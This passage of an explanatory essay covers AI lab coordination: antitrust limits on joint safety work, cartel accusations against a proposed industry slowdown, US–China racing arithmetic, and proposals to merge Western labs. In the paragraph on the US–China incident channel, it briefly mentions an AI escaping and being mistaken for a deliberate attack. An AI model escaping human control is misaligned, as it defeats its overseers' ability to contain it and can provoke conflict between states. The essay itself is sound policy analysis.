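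Much safety cooperation is probably lawful already. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold, which carries much more legal risk because it directly restricts development.

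The clearest official precedent is a 2014 statement on cyber threats by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It said companies were unlikely to run into antitrust problems for sharing technical details of attacks and defences, as opposed to prices, costs or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for reporting flaws in AI systems, but not necessarily for agreeing on when to release them.

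American guidelines from 2000, which the agencies withdrew in 2024, also protected joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the think tank ITIF's submission on new guidance, quotes this rule. A project between two of five leading labs could have met the condition, since the other three could compete with it. But a slowdown works best if all five join, which would leave no independent competitor.

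### Why critics call the plan a cartel

Amodei's essay suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Felstead suggests narrower legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators.

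The phrase "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers. David Sacks, the investor who expects a balance of power among AI systems, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A lawsuit filed in September claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had already made an illegal agreement at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

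The suspicion of collusion is reasonable because a slowdown could be profitable even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four labs each spend $40 billion a year on research, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all cut this to $20 billion, none falls behind and each saves $20 billion, while customers wait longer for better models. Outsiders could tell restraint from collusion more easily if an independent body set the limits, the labs spent the savings on safety, newcomers could still enter, and the agreement had an end date. Labs that only wanted higher profits would also have little reason to invite outside evaluators.

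Officials of both parties doubt that the labs need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, told labs with specific concerns that they "would get a meeting". Companies can ask the department to review a planned arrangement in advance, which would test how much existing law allows. But approval to share safety tests would not settle whether the labs could agree to limit the size of their training runs.

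The labs could avoid most of this problem by asking for a law instead of making an agreement. American competition law lets rivals lobby the government together, and if Congress required every lab to slow down, none would have to make a deal with its competitors. A law would also address Karpf's objection to letting the leader set the pace.

### Whether a Western slowdown would give China the lead

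President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind that American labs could slow down without losing their lead.

The size of American labs' lead limits how much time they could gain by slowing down. Suppose they worked at half speed while Chinese labs, on average seven months behind, kept their full pace. The American labs would lose half a month of their lead every month, so the Chinese labs would catch up after 14 months. By then the slowdown would have delayed the most advanced models by only seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. If Chinese labs also slowed to three-quarters of their pace, the lead would last 28 months and the delay would reach 14 months.

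Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could make a Western slowdown last longer, but they make it harder to persuade China to join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

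China has an understandable reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it in second place. If such an agreement lowered the value of joint restraint to China from 10 to 7 in the first table, China would do better by racing while the United States held back, which is worth 8. Better inspections would not remove that incentive. The United States would also have to offer something, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, and many American officials would consider that too much to concede.

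After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, and regular talks could lead to shared tests. But neither government agreed to limit training, and reporting accidents doesn't require a country to slow down.

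### Ending the race by merging

If the labs merged into one project, they would not need to trust one another. Forethought's 2024 research note on merging the Western labs examines how this would affect racing, the concentration of power and security. It leans against a merger, mainly because of concerns about concentrated power.

Merging the Western labs into one project would end the race between them. The project's nearest rival would then probably be a Chinese lab about seven months behind, instead of an American one only weeks behind. But Forethought is unsure whether a merger would reduce racing overall, because China might respond by speeding up or stealing models.

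A single project would also remove several checks on its leaders. Employees who objected to its methods could not join a Western competitor, customers could not switch, and no rival lab could recognise its false claims. A government that controlled the project would gain more power over its own citizens. Separate labs with shared inspectors would keep some of these checks, but they would have to solve the assurance problem.

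Merging labs into a single project could make the theft of a frontier model more or less likely. If five labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having a frontier model stolen, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one lab will. A merged project would be safer if its own chance of theft were below 41 per cent. It could concentrate its guards and engineers in fewer places and get more help from the state, but it would also be a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

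OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If every lab made this promise and kept it, a lab that fell behind would have no reason to cut safety to catch up. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and labs tend to think they are the careful ones. When two labs are nearly level, each can also claim that the other should stop. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has applied the promise to Anthropic, even though both are automating their research and Altman has endorsed much of Amodei's plan. Investors who have put billions of dollars into OpenAI would probably resist, and an agreement with Anthropic to stop competing could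 break antitrust law.
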